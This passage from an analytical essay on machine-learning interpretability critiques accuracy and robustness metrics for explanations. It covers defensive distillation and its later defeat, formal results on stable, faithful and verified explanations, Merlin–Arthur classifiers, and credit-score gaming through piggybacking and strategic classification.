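Dividing by the gap before training also causes problems. If untrained officers do equally badly with both groups, that gap is zero and γ is undefined. The condition then fails for every γ if a guide leaves a positive gap, and holds for every γ otherwise. A very small initial gap is nearly as bad. If officers start with a gap of half a point and end with one of 1.5 points, γ is 3, though few lenders would care about the difference. If gamed applications are easier to judge at the start, the right-hand side is negative and a lower γ no longer means a better result.

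Sampling error makes this worse. With 500 applicants in each group, the ten-point gap in the example has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 points. The relative uncertainty in guide B's γ of 0.5 is at least as large. Anyone who reports γ should probably also report the four error rates, since they contain all the information in γ and more.

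### The published scores

Dhurandhar and colleagues use the framework to score several existing methods, but the scores are hard to compare because the target models and baselines vary a great deal. For LIME, the attribution method that fits a linear model near one case, the task was to find the features that mattered in classifying book reviews. The baseline was choosing features at random, and δ is 0.1. In another example, the target model was an engineer at a semiconductor plant, who read a list of at most four rules and found a problem with some gas flows. The share of silicon wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the share of bad wafers fell from 20% to 19%, which gives a δ of 0.95. These scores don't show that LIME was far more interpretable than the rules, because random choice is easy to beat and the engineer had to repair a factory process, which takes more than making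 a better prediction.

The 2018 version also compares decision sets with decision lists, using 47 students as the target models. In a decision list, each rule applies only if all the earlier ones did not, while the rules in a decision set can be read independently. This comparison is closer to what most people mean by interpretability, since it concerns how well people can work with a model they are shown. But the baseline is another readable model, so δ shows which format is better for students, not how much either helps them.

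Another row concerns the choice of prototypes, which are typical examples that stand for a larger dataset. The target model labels a new image by finding the most similar prototype. Dhurandhar and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 200 prototypes that a method called MMD-critic chose from 1,500 images. The baseline used 200 random prototypes. In the workshop paper, δ is 0.24, a cut in errors of about three-quarters, and γ is 0.98. They conclude that MMD-critic is much more accurate than random choice and about as robust. However, the 2018 version gives MMD-critic a δ of 0.92, a cut of only 8%. For a rival method, k-medoids, the table in that version gives 0.73 but the figures in the text work out at 0.80, so I would not rely much on any single entry.

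The robustness test for prototypes used ten test sets, S_R, each with images of only one digit, so it measured how the classifier coped with a change in the mix of digits, not with an attacker. Some digits are easier than average and some are harder. Since a balanced test set is the ten digits combined, the ten gaps should largely cancel if they are averaged with their signs, and γ would then be one number close to zero divided by another. The workshop paper does not explain how the ten results were combined, and the 0.98 may rest on absolute differences, which the definition does not mention.

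The other three rows in the workshop paper's table give γ as 0, but nobody had tested those methods for robustness, as Dhurandhar and colleagues say for LIME. They set S_R equal to the ordinary population and entered 0. By their own Proposition 1, the condition then holds for every γ, so 0 is no more correct than 1 or 50. "Not tested" would have been a better entry, because 0 looks like perfect robustness and sorting the table by γ would put the untested methods above the two that were tested.

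### Checking the figure for defensive distillation

Only one row of the workshop paper's table involves an attack. That row lists a δ of 1.27 and a γ of 0.8 for defensive distillation, a technique for protecting neural networks. Dhurandhar and colleagues interpret these values to mean that the network became slightly more robust and slightly less accurate.

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed the technique in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They train a network on images and their correct labels, then train a second network of the same size on the first one's probabilities. A badly written 7 might then carry the label "60% a 7 and 40% a 1". The network computes its probabilities from a set of numbers, which they first divide by a constant called the temperature. They set the temperature as high as 100 during training and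 return it to 1 when the network is in use. On MNIST, this reduced the success rate of their attack from 95.89% to 0.45%.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) later found that defensive distillation had mostly disabled the existing attacks and left the network's weaknesses in place. Many attacks use the gradient to find the small changes to an image that most affect the output. Training at a high temperature makes the network so confident that its gradient is too small for the computer to store and rounds to zero. Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that avoid this problem. The one that minimises the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the original and altered images succeeded on 100% of MNIST images for both a standard and a distilled network.

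These are the results from which Dhurandhar and colleagues say they computed their figures. It is easy to put them into the definition. The standard network misclassifies 0.5% of clean images and 100% of attacked ones, a gap of 99.5 points. If δ is 1.27, the distilled network misclassifies about 0.6% of clean images, and it also misclassifies 100% of attacked ones, a gap of 99.4 points. So γ is 0.999, or 1 for any practical purpose. Even the tiny improvement arises only because the distilled network makes more mistakes on clean images. (The δ of 1.27 is harder to check, since Carlini and Wagner give the clean accuracy of the standard network only.)

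Dhurandhar and colleagues probably got the 0.8 they entered as γ by dividing distances from Carlini and Wagner's paper, though this is an inference from the numbers. Carlini and Wagner report how far, on average, their attack had to move an image to change its label. When the attacker could pick the easiest wrong digit, the distance was 1.36 for the standard network and 1.7 for the distilled one. With a randomly chosen wrong digit, the distances were 1.76 and 2.2. Both ratios are exactly 0.8, while the ratio for the hardest wrong digit is about 0.9.

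The ratio of distances is a reasonable measure of robustness, since it means that an attacker has to alter an image 25% more to fool the distilled network. But γ is defined in terms of errors, and by that definition distillation gained nothing against this attack. One could connect the two measures by limiting how far the attacker may alter an image. With a distance limit of about 1.5, for example, the attack would presumably fail more often on the distilled network, and γ would fall below 1. The definition doesn't specify a limit, so whoever builds S_R would have to choose one.

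### How much γ depends on the attack

Defensive distillation also shows how sensitive γ is to the choice of attack. In a companion paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made a few small changes to the attack that Papernot and colleagues had used. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images against the distilled network and 86% against a standard one. They warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

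The table below estimates γ by dividing one success rate by the other, which is close enough because errors on clean images are around 1% or less.

| Attack on MNIST | Success on the standard network | Success on the distilled network | Approximate γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original attack of Papernot and colleagues | 95.89% | 0.45% | 0.005 |
| The modified attack of Carlini and Wagner | 86% | 96.4% | 1.1 |
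| The distance-minimising attack of Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

The networks come from different training runs, but they have the same design and perform the same task. Someone who calculated γ in early 2016 would have found an almost perfect defence, but repeating the calculation a year later would have shown no benefit. A low γ is therefore evidence only about the attacks in S_R. Carlini and Wagner similarly recommend that anyone who proposes a defence work out why existing attacks fail before relying on that failure.

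A further difficulty with S_R is that its definition uses the same sample before and after the target model receives its information, whereas each attack in the table produced new images for each network. Following the definition strictly would mean showing the distilled network images that fool the standard one. Carlini and Wagner also tried this, using settings from 0 to 40 to control how confidently the images fooled the standard network. At 40, every image also fooled the distilled network, while a setting of about 20 was enough to fool a second standard network almost every time. So γ would look good at a weak setting but would again be close to 1 at a strong one.

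For a lender, the fixed sample is the bigger concern. The gamed applications in the example come from people who learned to raise their credit limits because the old score rewarded low card usage. Guide B does well against them by teaching officers to look at total debt. Once applicants know this, they may move debts into a partner's name or delay a purchase until after the decision. The γ of 0.5 measures how officers using Guide B handle the old trick. A fairer test would let applicants respond to each guide before measuring the errors.

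### Whose robustness γ measures

Even with a perfect choice of S_R, γ covers only part of what people mean by robust interpretability. The manipulated cases go to the target model, so γ measures whether the officer's judgements hold up. This is what the opening section calls prediction robustness, applied to the officer's predictions instead of the score's. The definition does not cover manipulation of the explanation itself, because it has a symbol for the information that the procedure communicates but none for a tampered version of it.

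An explanation could therefore be very fragile without affecting γ. Two almost identical applicants might receive quite different feature attributions, but if officers learned to ignore the attributions and look at total debt, the fragility would not affect their errors. γ would also fail to expose the dishonest lender who chooses a convenient explanation, and in one use of the framework such a lender could even get a better δ. When there is no obvious measure of performance, as with explanations of single decisions, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using people's confidence in the complex model instead. A reassuring but false explanation could raise confidence more than an honest one, which would improve δ. If it reassured people equally in unusual cases, γ would be good as well.

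This is a problem for anyone who cites the framework to support including explanation robustness in interpretability. The framework formalizes the component answer, but the robustness it covers is that of the person or model receiving the explanation.

### Would complete testing make robustness unnecessary?

If Dhurandhar and colleagues are right that a model tested on every possible case would not also need robustness, then in principle interpretability needs only δ. They add that low error over the whole population already captures robustness in a sense.

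For pictures of digits, the claim about testing every point is hard to dispute. A 7 with a few altered pixels is still a 7, and a classifier that is right about every possible picture cannot be fooled by any of them. But this is much more demanding than a low average error. Suppose one ordinary applicant in a thousand has a file that a model always misjudges. These files add only 0.1 percentage points to the average error, but an attacker who finds out about them can submit only files of this kind. Dhurandhar and colleagues deal with this by requiring that adversarial cases be at least moderately probable in the target population, which excludes freakish outliers. That requirement makes sense for accidental errors, but attackers choose cases that work, so how probable a case is depends on whether it fools the model.

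Lending raises a deeper problem, because an applicant's features do not determine whether they will repay. Of two people with card usage of 30%, one may have paid off debt and the other may have asked the card company for a higher limit. A lender could test its model on every possible combination of features before launch and find that its estimates matched the repayment rates exactly. If more people then raised their limits, the repayment rate among those with low usage would fall, as it fell from 89% to 84% in the earlier example, and the estimates would be wrong for features the lender had already tested. No test before launch could have detected this, because people start gaming the score in response to the launch.

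The workshop paper opens with an example where the same thing could easily happen. A neural network had learned to detect malware very accurately, and people later found that it relied mainly on the comments in the code, which were missing or badly written in the malicious programs. Dhurandhar and colleagues use this to show how interpreting a complex model can lead to a simple rule. An analyst who learned the rule would do well on the existing test files, so δ would be low. But the rule works only as long as malware writers don't write good comments, and they would have a reason to start once they learned of the rule.

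The claim holds if the target population is defined as the people who will apply once the system is in use and its weaknesses are known. Suppose 30% of these applicants game the score. Untrained officers would err on 23% of all applicants, officers with guide A on 20.5% and officers with guide B on 19.5%. This would make δ 0.89 for A and 0.85 for B, so the lender could choose B using δ alone, without γ, as Proposition 1 implies. But the lender has to choose a guide before it can know that the figure will be 30%.

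The framework therefore supports the component answer less strongly than its two-part form suggests. If γ is only a rough guide to accuracy for people the lender has not yet met, someone who takes interpretability to mean understanding how the model works can say that γ measures something other than interpretability.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) take roughly that position in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Dhurandhar and colleagues describe as possibly the closest work to their own. Doshi-Velez and Kim list robustness with fairness, privacy and reliability among the other things people want from a machine learning system, and see interpretability as a way to confirm that a system has them. If an analyst reads the malware detector, notices that it depends on comments and concludes that it will be easy to evade, then on this view the detector was interpretable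 enough for the analyst to see that it was not robust. With δ and γ, the same discovery would count against the interpretability of the procedure that gave the analyst the rule.

### What its authors did next

Three of the four authors later developed methods for improving simple models, and kept the first half of the framework. *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018) cites the framework for the idea that the simple model's complexity should stay fixed. Its method, ProfWeight, attaches small classifiers to the intermediate layers of a neural network to measure how early the network becomes confident about each training example. It then retrains the simple model with more weight on the easy examples, those on which the network becomes confident early.

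They tried it on data from about 100,000 silicon wafers, where engineers preferred a decision tree to a neural network. The tree's accuracy rose from 74.3% to 87.3%, compared with 91.2% for the network. This gives a δ of 0.49, which is better than most results in the original table, and the task mattered to the people involved. They don't report a γ, but they did train the tree on the earlier wafers and test it on the most recent 30%. This checks whether the tree can handle gradual changes in the factory, but not whether it can handle inputs deliberately altered to fool it.

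In lending, a method of this kind could plausibly improve δ and worsen γ. ProfWeight gives less weight to training examples that look hard, which it treats as outliers. A borrower who raised a credit limit, had low card usage and then defaulted would look like an outlier as long as few people used the trick. The simple model would then learn even less from the few early cases that could have warned the lender. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a lender could do so fairly easily by comparing the two gaps before and after applying the method.

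The follow-up method, SRatio, also accounts for which examples are hard for the simple model. Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and Luss (2019) describe it in *Enhancing Simple Models by Exploiting What They Already Know*, and report that it beat the competing methods in 16 of 27 comparisons and tied for best in the rest. Both Greek letters have new meanings in that paper, where γ is the margin by which a complex model must be more accurate than the simple one for SRatio to learn from it.

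## What has been proved about robust explanations

Dhurandhar and colleagues use γ to test a person's judgements on manipulated cases, not the explanation itself. Other researchers have defined robustness for the explanation directly, as a limit on how much it may change when the case changes. This lets them prove which other properties a robust explanation can have and which it must sometimes lack.

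### Stability as a limit on change

Write E(x) for the explanation of case x, such as a list of attributions. E is continuous if it never jumps, so that a small enough change in x always produces as small a change in E(x) as anyone could ask for. A Lipschitz bound is stricter, because it also limits the rate of change. It requires a number C such that, for any two nearby cases u and v,

distance between E(u) and E(v) ≤ C × distance between u and v

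Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, make this bound the first of their four axioms for reliable explanations.

The size of C depends on both the model and the kind of explanation. Suppose a score depends only on card usage and falls by 0.5 points for each percentage point of usage. The gradient is −0.5 for everyone, so C can be 0. An additive attribution changes by 0.5 points for each percentage point (it is −30 for someone at 60%), so the smallest possible C is 0.5. More generally, if the model's output changes by at most L per unit of input, and the explanation changes by at most M per unit of output, then the explanation changes by at most L × M per unit of input. Sengupta and colleagues use a one-feature linear model like this one to show that the bound can't be tightened without further assumptions.

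Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use a related measure, max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation over all inputs within a set distance. This measure is suited to studying attacks, because an attacker would look for the nearby input that changes the explanation most. Sengupta and colleagues instead average over ordinary disturbances such as noise, and explicitly exclude attacks. An explanation can do well on that average and still change a lot at one nearby input, which an attacker could find.

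Stability alone is worth very little on either measure. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation has the lowest max-sensitivity. An example is the letter that gives low income as the reason for every refusal. Sengupta and colleagues found that a constant explanation scored a perfect 1 for reliability, while a gradient-based method that responded to the data scored about 0.21 on their test of stability over time.

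*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) combines robustness and fidelity into a single trust score, a weighted sum of the two. With equal weights, an explanation with a robustness of 1 and a fidelity of 0.2 gets the same score as one with a robustness of 0.4 and a fidelity of 0.8. An attribution method can give every feature zero importance, as TreeSHAP, a method for decision trees, does on some overfitted models. The procedure adds a tiny constant to each zero to avoid dividing by zero. If nearby cases also get only zeros, the explanation counts as perfectly robust, though it contains no information.

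*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a safer rule that requires faithfulness to stay above one threshold and instability below another. A stable but empty explanation would fail the faithfulness test. The main version of the method estimates instability from sampled neighbours, so its certificate probably gives less protection against an attacker who searches for an unusual neighbour.

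### Advice that has to change direction

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that for some models no attribution can be continuous and also give recourse to everyone who could have it. Their requirement for recourse is lenient. If a person can get the result they want through a change within their reach, the attribution must point towards one such change, no matter which, and can have any length. If no such change exists, the attribution can be anything.

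The conflict arises, for example, with a made-up lender that offers personal loans of up to £4,000 and secured loans of £10,000 or more, and refuses requests in between. It scores a request for x thousand pounds as |x − 7| − 3 and approves scores of zero or more. Each applicant is willing to change their request by up to £4,000.

Someone who asks for £5,000 can get a loan only by asking for less, because £10,000 is out of reach. Someone who asks for £9,000 can get one only by asking for more, while someone who asks for between £6,000 and £8,000 can get one by changing the amount in either direction. The attribution therefore has to be negative at £5,000 and positive at £9,000. If it is continuous, it must pass through zero, and it can only do so between £6,000 and £8,000. But an attribution of zero gives the applicant no direction, even though asking for either less or more would have secured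 a loan. The attribution must therefore be discontinuous if it is to give all these applicants a direction that gets them a loan.

Wachter and colleagues' method chooses the nearest counterfactual, so its advice jumps at £7,000. The advice to an applicant asking for £6,990 would be to ask for £2,990 less, while the advice to one asking for £7,010 would be to ask for £2,990 more. Averaging the advice given to neighbouring applicants removes the jump, but the advice to someone at exactly £7,000 is then to change nothing. Fokkema and colleagues show the same failure in SmoothGrad, which averages gradients around a case. For the model x², SmoothGrad gives 2x, which is zero at x = 0, even though a move in either direction would raise the output.

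The theorem's assumptions are mild. The benefit to the person must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change, and there must be some output for which keeping it isn't good enough but changing to another would be. The person must also be able to move along a straight line of possible inputs that is longer than their reach. Then the two properties conflict for at least one continuous model. A Lipschitz bound implies continuity, so the theorem rules out that kind of robustness too.

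The paper's title is stronger than this result, because many models cause no conflict. If applicants to the made-up lender could change their requests by only £2,000, nobody requesting between £6,000 and £8,000 could get a loan, and the attribution could pass through zero there without misleading anyone. Fokkema and colleagues also prove that the nearest counterfactual is continuous and gives recourse whenever the set of approved applications is convex, meaning that any mixture of two approved applications is also approved. The three-feature formula from the opening section meets this condition. But they expect a conflict in most models used in practice, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with a squared feature.

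They consider several ways out:

- **Ignore the jumps.** In the example there is only one, at £7,000. Fokkema and colleagues find this unsatisfactory, because everyone close to a jump has a near neighbour who receives very different advice.
- **Use only very simple models.** This works, but they consider it too restrictive.
- **Explain in terms of other features.** The made-up lender could tell people how far their request is from £7,000 and that the distance has to be at least £3,000. This explanation changes smoothly, and applicants choose the direction themselves.
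- **Give several options.** A letter that stated both distances to everyone would also change smoothly, although for someone asking for £4,500 the larger loan is out of reach.

Where the purpose is recourse, they put recourse first and treat robustness as secondary. This fits Hancox-Li's view that the need for robustness depends on what people want from an explanation. It is harder to reconcile with a strict version of the component answer, in which interpretability requires both continuity and recourse. No single-direction explanation of the made-up lender could then be fully interpretable, even though the lender's whole rule fits in one sentence. Someone who counts robustness as a component can avoid this problem by letting components trade off or by allowing explanations that list more than one option.

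### Faithfulness at a cutoff

Forcing an explanation to stay the same can make it less faithful, as the decision tree in the opening section showed. A Lipschitz bound lets us calculate the smallest resulting error. In the scorecard from the credit-score argument, an accurate attribution for card usage differs by 0.69 points between applicants at 30% and 30.1%. Suppose a regulator allowed attributions to change by at most 0.1 points per percentage point. The two attributions could then differ by only 0.01, so their errors would total at least 0.68, and at least one would be wrong by 0.34 or more. In general, if the model jumps by J between two cases a distance h apart, an explanation with Lipschitz bound C has errors that total at least J − C × h. Sengupta and colleagues similarly prove that an explanation faithful to the model on both sides of a jump cannot be stable there.

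Yeh and colleagues argue that much of the instability in real explanations comes from the explanation method rather than the model, and that removing this instability can make explanations more accurate. They measure inaccuracy by infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the output change the attributions predict and the actual change, over a chosen set of changes to the input. For an input change I, the attributions E(x) predict a change of I · E(x), and the actual change is f(x) − f(x − I).

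Their method replaces each explanation with a weighted average of the explanations of nearby cases. They prove that the smoothed explanation's max-sensitivity is no higher than the average max-sensitivity around the case. For infidelity, they prove that

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity nearby before smoothing

C₁ is small when the model behaves much more consistently across neighbouring cases than the explanation does. C₂ is at most 1, and is small when the errors of neighbouring explanations have opposite signs and cancel out. If C₁ is 0.04 and C₂ is 0.3, smoothing at least halves the infidelity. (The theorem as printed allows C₁ up to about 0.71, but the bound makes sense only below 0.25, where the denominator is positive.)

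The two results are compatible. At a sharp cutoff, the model itself is inconsistent across neighbours, so C₁ can be large, and the theorem then provides no guarantee. Smoothing the scorecard's attributions would give about 0.35 to everyone very close to 30% usage, although the correct values are 0.69 on one side and 0 on the other.

Yeh and colleagues' experiments show an improvement on both measures, up to a point. These are their results for local explanations of handwritten digits, where lower is better in both columns:

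| Explanation | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 4.12 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.23 | 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 2.75 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| Designed to minimise infidelity | 0.35 | 0.51 |

Smoothing helped both standard methods a great deal. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the explanation that Yeh and colleagues designed for low infidelity was the most faithful of those they tested (infidelity 0.04) but also the least stable (max-sensitivity 1.33). So a noisy method can become more stable and more faithful at once, but choosing among the better methods may still mean giving up some of one for the other.

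Later work has found similar results. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) describes MeTFA, a smoothing method that slightly lowered some explanations' scores on traditional measures of faithfulness but greatly raised them on new, robust versions of those measures. The gain is less impressive than it looks because the new measures reward the property that MeTFA was built to produce. Subhash and colleagues also report that smoothing can sharply reduce faithfulness, or raise it under certain assumptions.

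*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues more optimistically that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones. This may be a good rule of thumb for methods that already respond to the model, but the constant explanation shows that it isn't true in general. For the component answer, the cutoff proof means that a robustness requirement has to make exceptions where the model changes abruptly, because otherwise it would reward explanations for misdescribing the model.

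### Explanations with a built-in guarantee

Some explanations avoid this conflict because they cover a whole range of cases. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose current values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take within given ranges. It is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) gives a formal definition of this kind and notes that one decision can have several such explanations.

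The refused applicant from the opening section has an income of £30,000, card usage of 60% and one late payment, for a score of −15. Let income range from £24,000 to £36,000, card usage from 40% to 80%, and late payments from zero to two. To test a set of features, fix them and give the others their most favourable values:

| Features held fixed | Best possible score | Refusal guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
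| Late payments | 36 − 20 − 15 = 1 | No |
| Income and card usage | 30 − 30 − 0 = 0 | No |
| Income and late payments | 30 − 20 − 15 = −5 | Yes |
| Card usage and late payments | 36 − 30 − 15 = −9 | Yes |

Fixing income alone or card usage alone doesn't work either, so there are two minimal explanations. Both are correct and robust by definition, since changing the unlisted feature within its range can't alter the decision.

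The guarantee depends on the ranges. If card usage could fall to 30%, as it did when the applicant in the opening section obtained a higher credit limit, the best score with income and late payments held fixed would be 30 − 15 − 15 = 0, which means approval. The only remaining explanation would be the combination of card usage and late payments. So a lender that knows about the trick and sets its ranges to allow for it has to mention card usage.

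Even then, the guarantee covers only the features that the explanation leaves out. An applicant can still change the listed ones, and can infer from the guarantee that any successful change within the ranges must involve at least one of them. A dishonest lender can still choose the more convenient of two valid explanations. These explanations also aren't stable in the Lipschitz sense. With the original ranges, income and late payments guarantee a refusal at an income of £34,900 but not at £35,100.

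Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, treat the guarantee as a matter of degree. They measure the smallest change to the unlisted features that would flip the decision, which should be large, and the smallest such change to the listed features, which should be small. If the explanation lists card usage and late payments, income has to rise by £15,000 to flip the decision. If it lists income and late payments, card usage has to fall by 30 points. Divided by the typical spreads from the opening section, £10,000 and 15 points, these changes have lengths of 1.5 and 2, so the second explanation does slightly better on the first test. For neural networks, they estimate the distances with attacks, because methods that give proofs are too slow. As with γ, a stronger attack could give a less favourable result.

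### What verification costs

For the loan formula, each check takes one line of arithmetic. A neural network needs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no permitted change alters the output, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially. The usual procedure goes through the features one at a time, using the verifier to check whether the decision would stay the same if that feature varied along with those already allowed to vary. If so, the feature is allowed to vary too; otherwise, it stays in the explanation.

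Verifiers often run out of time. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) therefore sort features into those the verifier has proved irrelevant, those for which it has found a change that flips the decision, and those it could not settle. On a network with about 230,000 activation units, the standard procedure took about four hours per image of a handwritten digit and returned 452 of the 784 pixels, without finding a decision-flipping change for any of them. The new procedure took 74 minutes and returned 457 pixels, and it found a decision-flipping change for 207 of them. For small colour photographs, the time fell from about seven hours to just under two. These averages come from only three images each. On much smaller networks, they computed standard explanations up to 16 times faster than earlier methods.

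*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gains speed by using approximate bounds on the network's output. The bounds are conservative, so the guarantee still holds, but the explanation may contain unnecessary features. For one network that recognises traffic signs, FAME returned 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while the leading earlier method returned 338 in 185 seconds. On another such network, FAME was about ten times faster, but its explanations were larger, with 333 features compared with 313.

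Verified explanations of small image classifiers are now practical, but they can still contain hundreds of pixels. Few people could learn much from a list of 322 features, however firm the guarantee. Boumazouza and colleagues treat fidelity as a fixed requirement and compare explanations by size alone. Under that approach, something must be robust to count as an explanation at all, which is the strongest form of the component answer. But the guarantee doesn't make an explanation easier to understand, and extending it over a larger range usually makes the explanation longer.

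### A hostile prover

Merlin–Arthur classifiers are trained with an adversary. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) borrows the idea from the theory of interactive proofs. Arthur is a classifier that sees only part of each case, selected by one of two other programs. Merlin selects a part to help Arthur reach the right class, while Morgana selects one to make Arthur choose the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which program made the selection and may answer "Don't know!".

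Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can develop a private code. Suppose sea and sky are each as common in pictures of boats as in pictures of islands. Merlin could select the sea in every boat picture and the sky in every island picture. Arthur would then always be right, but a person looking at the selections would wrongly conclude that sea indicates a boat. Morgana can use this code to fool Arthur by selecting the sky in a boat picture. Arthur then has to stop trusting such features, and Merlin has to select something that distinguishes boats from islands.

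Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower bound on the precision of Merlin's selections, which is the probability that another case with the same selected feature belongs to the same class. Let c be the rate at which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class, and s the rate at which Morgana fools Arthur, each measured in the worse of two equally common classes. Then

precision ≥ 1 − c − ks / (1 − c + ks)

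Anyone can measure c and s on test data. If both are 5% and k is 1, precision is at least 90%. The factor k is harder to determine. It grows when Morgana is weaker than Merlin. It also grows when features that are spread across many cases in one class are concentrated in a few cases of the other, because Morgana then has few chances to exploit them. If k is 12, the guarantee falls to 56%, barely better than guessing. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that k stays small and cannot yet confirm this for a given dataset, although their measured precision was always above the bound they calculated.

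They also tested whether a dishonest operator could hide discrimination. Using census data, they trained a classifier to accept only men, with Merlin selecting one feature per person and being penalized for selecting sex. When Morgana didn't influence the training, Merlin's selections hid the discrimination by showing education for men and working hours for women. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin selected sex openly despite the same penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin's selections hide sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, about chance level, so the classifier no longer discriminated.

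This test left out marital status and relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. Merlin could otherwise have used them to pass on a person's sex. An outside auditor could run a separate Morgana against a company's classifier, but that Morgana would have to be about as capable as the company's Merlin.

Among these proofs, this one best supports treating robustness as a component of interpretability. Training against Morgana changes which features Merlin selects and makes them informative, so robustness is more than a check on a finished explanation. But Morgana can only choose among the true facts in a file, not change them, so this training does not protect against applicants who game a score by raising their credit limits.

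## Gaming and recourse in real lending

People sometimes pay a stranger to help them change their credit file and raise their score. Americans call one form of this piggybacking. There is good evidence of how much piggybacking could raise a score, but almost none of how many people do it.

### Renting a stranger's credit history

An American cardholder can add someone to an account as an authorised user, who may spend on the card but doesn't owe the debt. The account's full history then appears on that person's credit record, including the years before they joined. Families do this to help a spouse or child build a record. *Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes companies that began selling the same advantage in 2007. The customer pays a fee to be added to the account of a cardholder with a good record, who gets part of the fee. The customer never receives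 the card or its number.

Avery and colleagues at the Federal Reserve estimated how much a customer could gain. They took 232,467 credit records from 2003 and added an ideal account to each: a card opened in 1987, with a $15,000 limit, a balance of $1 and no missed payments. They recalculated every score with a model that Federal Reserve staff had built to imitate commercial ones. The model ranks people by percentile, from 0 to 100.

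The average gain was 6.9 points, but people with little credit history gained far more. Average scores rose from 37.9 to 60.3 for those whose oldest account was less than two years old, and from 44.6 to 64.0 for those with one or two accounts. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers became near-prime, and over a third of near-prime borrowers became prime. People who had recently fallen behind on payments benefited much less. Among subprime borrowers with two or more delinquencies in the past two years, only 7.9% reached near-prime.

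These gains are close to an upper limit, because the added card was at the 90th percentile for both age and credit limit. Avery and colleagues did not try to count how many people piggyback, because piggybacking is hard or impossible to identify in credit bureaus' records.

Avery and colleagues also did not measure how much piggybacking harms predictions. Their records end in December 2004, before the companies appeared, so most of the authorised users in them were presumably relatives or friends. For those people, the accounts carried a little information. When the model was rebuilt without authorised-user accounts, the KS statistic, a standard measure of how well a score separates good borrowers from bad ones, fell from 57.1 to 57.0. They also cite a Fitch Ratings report that found authorised-user accounts on the records of people with high FICO scores who had defaulted on mortgages. But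 35% of everyone in the Federal Reserve sample had such an account, so finding them among defaulters is weak evidence that piggybacking harms predictions.

The rebuilt model gives some support to Chen and colleagues' reply that lenders can design a score to prevent gaming. In this model, a lender could drop a feature that people can buy and lose almost no accuracy overall. The loss falls mainly on people with thin credit files whose relatives had added them to an account, and their scores dropped by 5.2 points on average.

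The law makes a more selective fix difficult. Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to consider a spouse's account if the applicant is an authorised user on it, but credit records generally don't show which authorised users are spouses. According to Avery and colleagues, FICO responded to piggybacking by giving all authorised-user accounts less weight, while VantageScore, a competing score, leaves them out. Piggybacking continues. Experian's *What Is Credit Card Piggybacking?* says that no law forbids paying to join an account, but warns that a lender could treat a loan obtained this way as fraud.

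Piggybacking shows that Lipton's example describes a real weakness in credit scores, but it is weaker evidence that this weakness is a failure of interpretability. Customers of these companies needed to know only that an old, well-kept account helps, and they were right. When FICO reduced the weight of such accounts, it made the score harder to game without changing how easy it was to understand.

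### A lender that expects applicants to respond

A lender can also plan for gaming. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, and *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites Hardt and colleagues (2016) for this line of work. The lender publishes a rule, and each applicant weighs the effort and expense of meeting it against the value of the loan. A lender that foresees this chooses the rule that will work best after applicants have responded.

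Suppose a lender wants to approve people whose card usage would be 30% or less if nobody were trying to influence the score. The loan is worth £200 to each applicant, and lowering reported usage costs £10 per percentage point in fees and effort. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 30%, everyone with a true usage of up to 50% will get under it. If it publishes a cutoff of 10%, only people with a true usage of up to 30% will, so the lender approves exactly the people it wanted.

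This result costs good borrowers money, since someone with a true usage of 25% must now spend £150 to get a loan the lender always meant to give them.

The result also depends on everyone facing the same cost. Suppose some applicants know a trick that costs only £4 per point. They can lower their usage by 50 points, so at a cutoff of 10% the lender approves them with a true usage of up to 60%. Even a cutoff of 0% would let in those with a true usage of up to 50%, and it would shut out good borrowers who pay £10 per point and start above 20%. When costs differ, the usage the lender sees reflects both how safe borrowers are and how good they are at gaming.

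Björkegren and colleagues show in simulations that manipulation can improve a lender's predictions if safer borrowers find it easier than riskier ones do, much as an exam that only well-prepared students can pass shows who prepared.

### The experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to test a scoring method designed to account for expected manipulation. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that score them on how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so their app paid cash to people whose phone use resembled that of, for example, a high earner.

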